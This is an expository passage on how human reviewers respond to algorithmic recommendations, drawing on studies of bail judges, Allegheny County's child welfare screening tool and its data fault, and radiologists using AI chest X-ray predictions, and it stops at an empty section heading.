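When Kentucky judges received an algorithm's recommendation, their decisions became more lenient at low and moderate risk and did not change at high risk. Albright tests two explanations of how a recommendation affects decisions. The conventional one is that an algorithm changes decisions only by improving the judge's prediction. This implies no change in Kentucky, because the recommendation followed mechanically from the risk level and added no information for a judge who already knew that level. The other is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake, which implies more leniency at low and moderate risk and none at high risk, as observed.

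The liability account can be written as a cut-off. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

p × M > q × D

where p is the probability of misconduct if the judge asks for no money, M is what such misconduct costs the judge, q is the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D is what the detention costs the judge. These are costs to the judge's reputation. M is high because a judge's mistakes, like a lender's, come to light only when the decision was lenient.

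In an invented example, q is 0.5, D is 1 and M is 5, so the judge demands money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation for leniency lets the judge share the blame, M might fall to 4, which would raise the cut-off to 12.5%. A defendant with an 11% risk would then go home without paying, although their estimated risk has not changed.

Blame can also make judges stricter. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Elections offer more systematic evidence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterward, and misconduct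 by defendants hardly changed. This fits the liability account, though judges might have done the same just to look tough before an election.

The Kentucky evidence undermines the conventional account more than it supports liability as the explanation. Some judges may have complied to defer to the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer a more general theory that covers such motives. In their theory, a recommendation changes what decision-makers want as well as what they believe, so they respond to it too strongly. McLaughlin and Spiess propose algorithms that withhold some recommendations, and show that this can improve the final decisions.

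Blame makes an organization's override rate harder to interpret. If a loan goes bad, an officer who overrode a "refuse" recommendation has to explain the default, while one who followed an "approve" recommendation can point to the system. A low override rate may therefore mean only that officers risk blame by disagreeing. Better training would not remove that risk, but requiring managers to judge overrides by the information available at the time might.

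A recommendation can also change decisions without changing much else. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied the same Kentucky law and found only a small increase in the number of people released from jail. Missed court dates and pretrial crime went up, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. None of this shows whether the judges who overrode the recommendation were right.

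### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, study 37,855 bail cases involving 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new crime. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

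The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, but the two kinds of override were similar in number because the algorithm recommended detention much less often than release. Of every 1,000 defendants, it recommended detaining about 160, and judges released some 86 of them. It recommended releasing the other 840, and judges detained about 100 of them.

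Angelova and colleagues evaluate these overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants, for example, with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores. Comparing misconduct rates between judges would be misleading, because a lenient judge releases riskier people and will see more misconduct even if the judge predicts it well. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will get the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient the judge is, so a difference in rates means that the judge ranked people differently, for better or worse.

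This leaves a gap in the data. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers fill the gap by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The method works as follows:

1. Take only the defendants whose scores are at or below some cut-off.
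2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, until the estimates cover the whole range of release rates among the judges.

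The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. This estimate depends on the line being right, but the line does not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with low scores. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

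### Ninety percent and ten percent

On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had made the decisions at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 2025 journal version of their paper reports the same split. In terms of the earlier error formula, most of these judges changed correct outputs to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong outputs to correct ones.

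The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. This estimate is less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14 points rather than 6. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the city had released everyone. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean that the judges detained the safer defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points in the estimate for the smaller detained group. The detained defendants may well have been as risky as the others.

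In a randomized trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024), a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions any more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool, or with a large language model, made the decisions less accurate. The trial doesn't directly contradict the other study, because it used a different tool and measured accuracy by counting correct and incorrect decisions, without matching release rates. But the results are a reason not to assume that any algorithm would beat most judges anywhere.

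### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and their release rates were nearly the same at every level of risk. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. This was the only statistically significant background characteristic; years of experience, a law degree, gender, race and party made no clear difference.

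Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to information that the algorithm did not have. For each group of judges, they built a model that imitated the group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so they must have been adding something useful, while the other judges did worse than theirs and would have improved by applying their own habits consistently.

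The written reports suggest that the weaker judges misjudged which facts predict misconduct. They were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts it well, and easier on people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, and less to race.

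Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. A chart in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the study, shows the drop reaching about 12 points by the second shift. The better judges showed no such drop. Across all judges, misconduct did not detectably fall after such cases, so the extra detentions appear to have prevented very little of it.

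Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, so having it is not enough. Reviewers also need to know which parts of it matter. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, who resisted wrong scores, are a more encouraging example of this ability.

### Could an organization give discretion only to its best reviewers?

Judges' skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise. Judges whose earlier cases predicted a result 1 point worse than the algorithm's were, on average, 0.69 points worse than the algorithm in their later cases.

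Picking out individual judges is much harder. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases in nearly three and a half years and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone can move that judge's rate by about 3 points in either direction, which is more than the average shortfall of 2.4 points. Halving this margin would take four times as many cases, or almost 14 years of work. The researchers say their estimates for single judges are mostly too imprecise to rely on. Their "better" judges are a looser group than the top 10% and include everyone whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

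Even this looser group did well as a whole. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the rate of the remaining judges was 3.5 points higher. Since the overall average was 2.4 points higher, the better group must have handled about 22% of the cases. This makes it possible to work out roughly what different rules would achieve at the same release rates:

| Who may override | Misconduct rate compared with the algorithm alone |
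|---|---|
| All judges | 2.4 points higher |
| No judges | Equal |
| Only the better group, on its present cases | About 0.3 points lower |
| Only the better group, on all cases | Up to 1.5 points lower |

Almost all of the gain comes from taking discretion away from the weaker judges. Letting the better judges keep it adds only 0.3 points, because they see so few of the cases. To gain more, the city would have to identify the cases where an override is most likely to help and send them to these judges. The estimates in the last two rows are probably optimistic, because the same data were used to choose the better group and to measure its performance.

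An organization that tried this would also need to protect its measurements. The comparison works only because the rota gives every judge a similar mix of cases. If a bank sent its hardest files to its best officers, those officers would soon look worse than the rest. If it stopped the other officers from overriding the algorithm, it could never find out whether they had improved. It could avoid both problems by continuing to assign every officer a random share of files and allowing overrides on them.

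The researchers suggest improving the system instead of selecting judges. The algorithm could take in the information that the better judges use. Judges could get regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct. They could also be instructed to ignore race and to check what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. These ideas follow from the differences between better and weaker judges, but it is unknown whether such instructions would lead a weaker judge to decide like a better one.

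### Is misconduct all that a judge should weigh?

A judge might release a riskier defendant for a good reason. Suppose one defendant has a 20% risk of misconduct and is the only carer of two children, and another has a 15% risk and no dependants. The algorithm would rank the second ahead of the first for release. A judge who releases the first instead accepts a risk 5 percentage points higher and keeps two children out of care. The study would count this as poor prediction, because it holds the release rate fixed and so treats every detention as equally harmful.

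The law in this city partly answers the objection. Judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. A judge who released the carer therefore made a mistake by that standard, even if the decision was humane. But we can't tell from the law what the judges were thinking, and Angelova and colleagues concede that a judge with other aims could do worse than the algorithm without being bad at prediction.

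They therefore test several such aims. To allow for judges who cared mainly about serious crime and not about missed court dates, the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. These tended to be the more accurate judges, which suggests that judges were not giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. To allow for judges who favoured certain kinds of defendant, the researchers also compared decisions within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges still did worse.

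These tests make it unlikely that the objection explains most of the shortfall. They can't rule out considerations that vary from person to person within such groups, like the two children. Still, a judge who was accepting some risk to be merciful would be unlikely to detain people who have no telephone, or to detain more people after a bad shift.

The objection is stronger where the law lets the decision-maker pursue several aims. In sentencing, for example, a judge may consider punishment or a defendant's youth as well as the risk of reoffending. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores changed the length of sentences for serious crimes without a robust fall in reoffending, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The judges may have used the scores badly, or they may have been pursuing other aims. An organization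 has to decide what its reviewers may consider before it can tell whether their overrides are errors.

Imai and colleagues raise a different problem, which exists even if misconduct is the only concern. A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but not how much intervening would change the risk. Two defendants might each have a 30% risk of misconduct if released without bail, while cash bail would cut the first one's risk to 10% and leave the second one's at 30%. They would get the same score and the same recommendation, although bail would burden the second defendant without reducing the risk. Imai and colleagues propose scores that account for the outcome under each possible decision and for the burdens of detention, but they have not built one for use in court.

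The conditions that the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city set for release may explain some of their advantage. They were about 9 percentage points more likely than the others to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and about 13 points more likely to require supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from choosing better actions rather than making better predictions. The algorithm could recommend regular check-ins but not treatment.

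## Allegheny County's child welfare hotline: staff who receive wrong scores

The algorithms in the bail studies worked as intended, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child welfare staff wrong risk scores. This let researchers study whether human review protects an organization when its system breaks. The results are more encouraging than those from the bail courts, where most judges' overrides lowered accuracy.

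### Which calls lead to an investigation

The county receives about 15,000 calls a year from people worried about a child, according to the Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025). Many of the calls are about a need such as housing, not abuse. A call screener gathers details from the caller and from county records, and a supervisor decides whether to send an investigator to the family. A child can be left in danger if the county fails to investigate when it should, but an unnecessary investigation can traumatize the family. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges physical or sexual abuse. In most other cases, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, the county can choose whether to investigate. These cases make up about four-fifths of calls.

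In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for these discretionary calls. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains why. Screeners could already look up a family's records but struggled to make sense of them all. Staff had been investigating 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those investigations led to a foster placement. They had turned away a quarter of the highest-risk cases.

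The first version of the tool used more than 100 facts about each child and the adults around them, such as earlier calls to the hotline and bookings in the county jail. It predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and how likely another call was if it did not. The software converted both predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child on the call.

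The screen showed a recommendation only when a child's placement score was 18 or more. The recommendation was labeled "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Despite the name, a supervisor could override it and document the reason. Supervisors did so often, and only 61% of the calls with this label led to an investigation. The county explains that many of these children were older and had long histories with child welfare, while the new allegation did not feel like abuse to the staff. Hospital data confirmed that such children had a higher risk of serious injury, but the county thought other services might suit them better than an investigation, so the recommendation could be wrong even when the prediction was right.

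### How researchers recovered the correct scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the period when some scores were wrong, mainly because some of the tool's database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures. A family with several earlier cases could therefore look as if it had none. The county's list of technical lessons describes what is probably the same fault, in which some queries searched tables before the data had reached them.

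The researchers recalculated the inputs from stored records and ran the same model on them, which gave them both the score the screener saw for each call and the score the screener should have seen. The recalculated score is only approximately right, because records change after a call, for example when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator. It is also "correct" only in the sense that the software worked as intended. Given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the model's first version ranked them in the right order about 70% of the time.

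The study left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls. The two scores were equal or close for most of them.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

The tool changed which calls staff investigated, but not the overall share, which stayed at about 45%. Among calls whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet when the displayed score was wrong, staff decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one.

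| What the screener saw | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was the same or lower | About 30% |

Among calls with a score of 11–15, staff investigated twice as often when the score was too low. If they had simply followed the score, they would have investigated all of these calls at the same rate. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even if the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

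Staff resisted false alarms less well. They investigated 57% of the calls mistakenly labeled mandatory. Below the top range, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct scores. The study can't show how many of these families would have avoided an investigation if the score had been right.

The investigators never saw the scores, so their decisions are a partial check on these choices. In the 11–15 range, they opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the calls that staff sent for investigation despite a low score tended to involve families who needed help, at least in the investigators' judgement. Nobody visited the families whom staff turned away, so there is no similar check on those decisions.

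Staff could have produced much the same pattern without noticing the errors, by reading the file, forming a view and giving the score little weight. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm emphasized history and left out context, and they rarely changed their decision to match. Working this way limits the harm from wrong scores, but also the benefit of correct ones. The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that Allegheny's staff gave the scores more weight than that.

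### Why they could resist

The fault corrupted only the tool's copy of the data. Staff still had the caller's account and could read the correct figures in the county's records, which makes this kind of fault easy to withstand. If the county had mistakenly merged two people's files, the error would have misled the screener as well as distorting the tool's score.

Everyone who worked there when the tool arrived also had experience judging calls without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have helped screeners notice the zeros, or it might have led them to think they did not need to open the records.

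A typical call took 30 to 60 minutes to process, far longer than a bail hearing. This protection failed when time ran short in late 2017. Short of staff and facing more calls than usual, screeners began sorting calls into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some calls in the "not serious" pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores.

Finally, staff had authority to disagree with the tool. They could investigate a call with a low score without a supervisor's approval, but needed that approval to turn away a call with the mandatory label. This may be one reason staff resisted mistaken labels less well than scores that were too low. In a review of research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that some interviewed screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required.

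Correcting individual scores did not fix the software. In a survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. The county later gave staff a way to report such scores and began building automatic alerts for inputs that change sharply. An alert that counts zeros would probably catch this kind of fault sooner than reviewers who see one family at a time.

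The earlier error formula gives a rough idea of what review is worth as insurance against faults. The reviewer in that example, who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs, adds 8.5 errors per 1,000 cases when the system errs in 5% of them. Suppose a fault raises the system's error rate to 30%. The reviewer now corrects 120 errors and introduces 21, a gain of 99. If f is the share of cases that arrive during a fault, review lowers the total number of errors when

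99 × f > 8.5 × (1 − f)

or when f is above about 8%, which is roughly one month a year. If monitoring catches a yearly fault within a week, review no longer pays for itself on accuracy alone. An organization with poor monitoring therefore has more reason to keep its reviewers.

### Racial disparities, compared with what?

Whether staff narrowed or widened racial disparities depends on what their decisions are compared with, and one comparison is with the tool acting alone. Race is not an input to the tool, but it is correlated with inputs such as criminal records. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children scored 15 or more, compared with 39% of white children, so investigating every child in that range would have produced a gap of 8 percentage points in investigation rates. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites research suggesting that caseworkers' overrides reduce racial disparities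 in child welfare, whereas judges' overrides more often favour white defendants.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after staff began using the tool, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, with no significant effect on disparities. Later studies found larger changes. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk calls from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among families under investigation, the gap in removals of children from home fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Two of the study's three authors helped to build the tool.

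That study's comparison group was calls that the county must investigate by law, since the tool could not affect whether staff investigated them. Its estimates are sound only if, without the tool, the racial gap would have changed in the same way for both kinds of call. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of work by Stanford researchers, reports that the gap in investigations shrank by 32%, though this result was not statistically significant. The pandemic and other policy changes introduced alongside the tool also complicated the Stanford team's analysis.

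Critics put more weight on the racial gap that remains. AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* describes an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, which found that the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. According to the county's 2019 account, the gap in opened cases narrowed mainly because staff opened more cases for white children. The remaining gap may still be too large, and the narrowing is an improvement only if the additional cases helped those children.

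### Two randomized trials

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, but only for families chosen at random. The teams received only a prediction, with no mandatory label, and they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

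The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated, so they avoided the blind spot in the Allegheny study. Access to the score cut hospital visits for injuries from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the index, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established.

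Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Teams with the score also referred more often in their notes to who was in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which the model did not use. Allegheny added the current allegation to the model's second version because screeners asked for it and trusted the score more with it included. As a result, screeners have less information that the model lacks.

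The trial also suggests that a mandatory rule would have added little, because showing the team the score had already achieved most of the possible gain. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not see the score, and only 0.1 above when it did.

The trial offers little certainty about racial disparities because only 170 of the children were Black. Allegheny's summary reports a statistically significant reduction in hospitalization disparities. But the reductions in health disparities are not significant in the February 2026 version of the paper, where the researchers explain that a software problem had affected an earlier test.

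*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where the response to scores was more direct. When supervisors could see the score, the highest-risk children received more foster placements and services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

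### The tool by 2026

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page, still describes the tool as in use and supporting professional judgement. The page gives no thresholds, but the county's 2024 review does. By then, two software defaults had replaced the mandatory label. One preselects an investigation if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. The other preselects no investigation if the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults, and regularly do. The low-risk default now has broader criteria than in 2019, when the score had to be below 11 and every child at least 12.

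In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score, so a recommendation has replaced the prediction. The staff who did not simply follow the wrong scores during the fault could see the number, but a screener who sees only the protocol's name can no longer notice that a score of 3 looks odd for a family with a long record. If the same fault returned today, its zeros could place some families under a default against investigation, and a supervisor would have to override that default to send anyone to the house.

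## Chest X-ray reading: why radiologists gained nothing on average from AI predictions

In Allegheny County, the call screeners' own information protected some families from wrong scores. Radiologists, by contrast, usually see a good AI prediction and have to work out how much it adds to what they have already seen. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this. The AI system was more accurate than most of the 227 participating radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average.

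### The experiment

The radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for US hospitals, or for a hospital group in Vietnam. They diagnosed past patients of Stanford's hospitals, drawn from a pool of 324. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

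Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether radiologists also saw the patient's history and whether they saw AI predictions, which made four conditions. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an AI system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert uses only the image, and it gave probabilities, not recommendations, so each radiologist chose their own cut-off.

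Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. A group of 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without a prediction.

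Many chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. The researchers therefore measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. The panel assessed every patient, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability estimate for it was above 50%.

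### A better AI system and no average gain

One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided judgement scored 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements contained useful information that CheXpert's prediction lacked.

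When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their estimates came no closer to the panel's on average, and they took about 4% longer. Access to the patient's history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the panel's by 4%.

Radiologists gained nothing on average because gains in some cases were offset by losses in others. They became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The predictions also helped when radiologists had been unsure on their own, and did harm when they had already been confident that the finding was absent.

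The average effect depends slightly on the measure. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) counted right and wrong answers across all 15 findings for which the radiologists had AI predictions. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about half a percentage point.

The finding that AI assistance brought no average gain held up under other standards of accuracy, but the claim that CheXpert was better than most radiologists is less secure. CheXpert outperforms only 43% of the radiologists if the other participants' average judgement replaces the panel's, and 61% if the comparison includes only cases on which the panel had a clear view.

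### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of someone who combines evidence correctly. They used a rule for how people update a probability, written in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. The version of the rule that fits the radiologists best is:

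log-odds with AI = b × (log-odds of the AI's prediction − log-odds of the base rate) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The base rate is how common the finding is, so the bracket measures how far the AI's prediction is from what a radiologist would expect before looking at the patient. Someone who weighted both sources correctly would have b and d equal to 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which means the radiologists relied too little on the AI. Open distrust is probably not the reason, since only 16% of the participants said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

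The bracket itself is also wrong because it treats the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist saw, although both come from the same image. It should contain only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading.

Suppose a finding has a base rate of 15%, close to the average in the experiment. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the AI's prediction is also 30%. The log-odds are −0.847 for 30% and −1.735 for 15%, so the bracket is 0.887 and the rule gives

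0.26 × 0.887 + 0.88 × (−0.847) = −0.515

which is a probability of 37%. If the AI's prediction comes entirely from the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 30%. The radiologist has mistaken a repetition for a second opinion. This can change what happens to the patient. The typical participant treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the cut-off for follow-up at one third. At 30% the patient goes home, and at 37% the patient comes back for more tests.

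The correct probability can even be below 30%. Suppose that, among patients with this kind of shadow, the AI predicts about 30% for one in five of those who have the finding and two in five of those who don't. A prediction of 30% should then halve the odds, lowering the probability from 30% to 18%. The radiologist has moved in the wrong direction, because 30% is high compared with the base rate but low for a patient with such a shadow.

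Under-reliance alone could not cause this harm. Let h be the radiologist's own log-odds and u the amount that the AI's prediction should add. A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight ends up at h + bu, where b is between 0 and 1. This value lies between h and the right answer, h + u. If h + bu is on the other side of the cut-off from h, then so is h + u, so every decision that changes will change to the one the evidence supports. Under-reliance does lose some of the possible improvement. In the example, if the AI's prediction were 5% and all of its information were new, the right answer would be 11%, but the radiologist would move only from 30% to 26%.

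A model with under-reliance alone predicts that assistance helps at every level of AI prediction, which is not what happened. The model with both errors reproduces the losses from uncertain predictions. The researchers also sorted the readings by how an adjustment that ignores the overlap compares with the correct one:

| Adjustment that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel when AI is shown |
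|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct one | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The changes, weighted by their shares of the readings, average about +0.002. This is close to zero because a large gain on a quarter of the readings cancels smaller losses on the rest.

A hospital that responded by telling its radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates less accurate, because more trust helps only when the prediction contains information they don't already have. With b raised to 1, the radiologist in the example would report 54% instead of 37%, even further from the correct 30%.

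### A person or the AI, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best choice has the lowest total of

m × V + C

where V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, counted in missed findings, m is the cost of a missed finding in dollars, and C is the cost of the reader's time. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient with or without AI, and the AI costs nothing.

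When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, seeing its prediction improves radiologists' answers, but the AI alone does better still and is free. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do best without seeing its prediction, though even with it they do better than the AI alone.

How many cases should go to a person depends on m, the cost of a missed finding, because a radiologist's $10 reading is worth paying for only if it reduces V by more than 10/m. The radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of one missed finding in every ten patients if m is $100, but only one in every thousand if m is $10,000. In the study's estimates for airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost all cases if m is below $100. If m is very high, people should read 51% of cases, mostly without AI. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this division results in fewer costly mistakes and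 saves $4.90 of reading time per patient.

The result reverses if radiologists combine the evidence correctly. More information can't make their readings worse, so there is never a reason to hide the prediction, and every case that needs a radiologist goes to one who can see it. Even then, if each missed finding costs $10,000, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only have confirmed its answer. Assistance would also look better if it made radiologists faster.

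Sargeant and colleagues preferred, for legal reasons, showing loan officers uncertain predictions with a warning flag to withholding them. The radiologists' results suggest that withholding them is better, at least for accuracy, although nobody in the experiment saw a flag.

The calculation also considers only one finding at a time, and an AI system that rules out airspace opacity has not ruled out a broken rib. If someone still has to check the image for other findings, much of the saving disappears. Radiologists who receive only the cases on which the AI was uncertain may also realize this and start to read them differently.

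### How much of the information is shared

The theory of case allocation explains more generally when assistance helps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases, and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent alarms, it is 83%. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's alarm, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the two alarms as independent will believe it is 83%.

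In their model, a person and an AI system each hold some of a common pool of equally good clues. The person knows how good each source is but treats them as independent. In a simplified version with no prior knowledge, someone who averages n separate clues has an average squared error of 1/n. If the person has h clues, the AI has a clues, and s of them are the same, the person averages h + a clues without realizing that s of them appear twice. The error is then

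(h + a + 2s)/(h + a)²

Some invented numbers show how the best arrangement changes:

| Person's clues | AI's clues | Shared clues | Error of person alone | Error of AI alone | Error of person with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.068 | Person with AI |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.112 | Person alone |
| 10 | 15 | 9 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.069 | AI alone |

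In this version, showing a person the AI's output always helps if the person already has less than half of the AI's clues. If the person has more than half, showing a weak AI's output does harm. If the AI keeps gaining clues while the overlap stays the same and people keep counting shared clues twice, the AI alone eventually does best. Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the full model, and say the way to postpone that outcome is for people to learn to use AI better.

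An organization can also reduce the overlap by having its reviewers focus on information the AI does not use, instead of rereading the same image or file.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that when nobody knows how two sources overlap, a rule for combining their predictions can be reliable in all circumstances only if it in effect always follows the same source. The theorem does not rule out collaboration when more is known, for example if one party only steps in to correct obvious mistakes.

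### The proposal for separate roles

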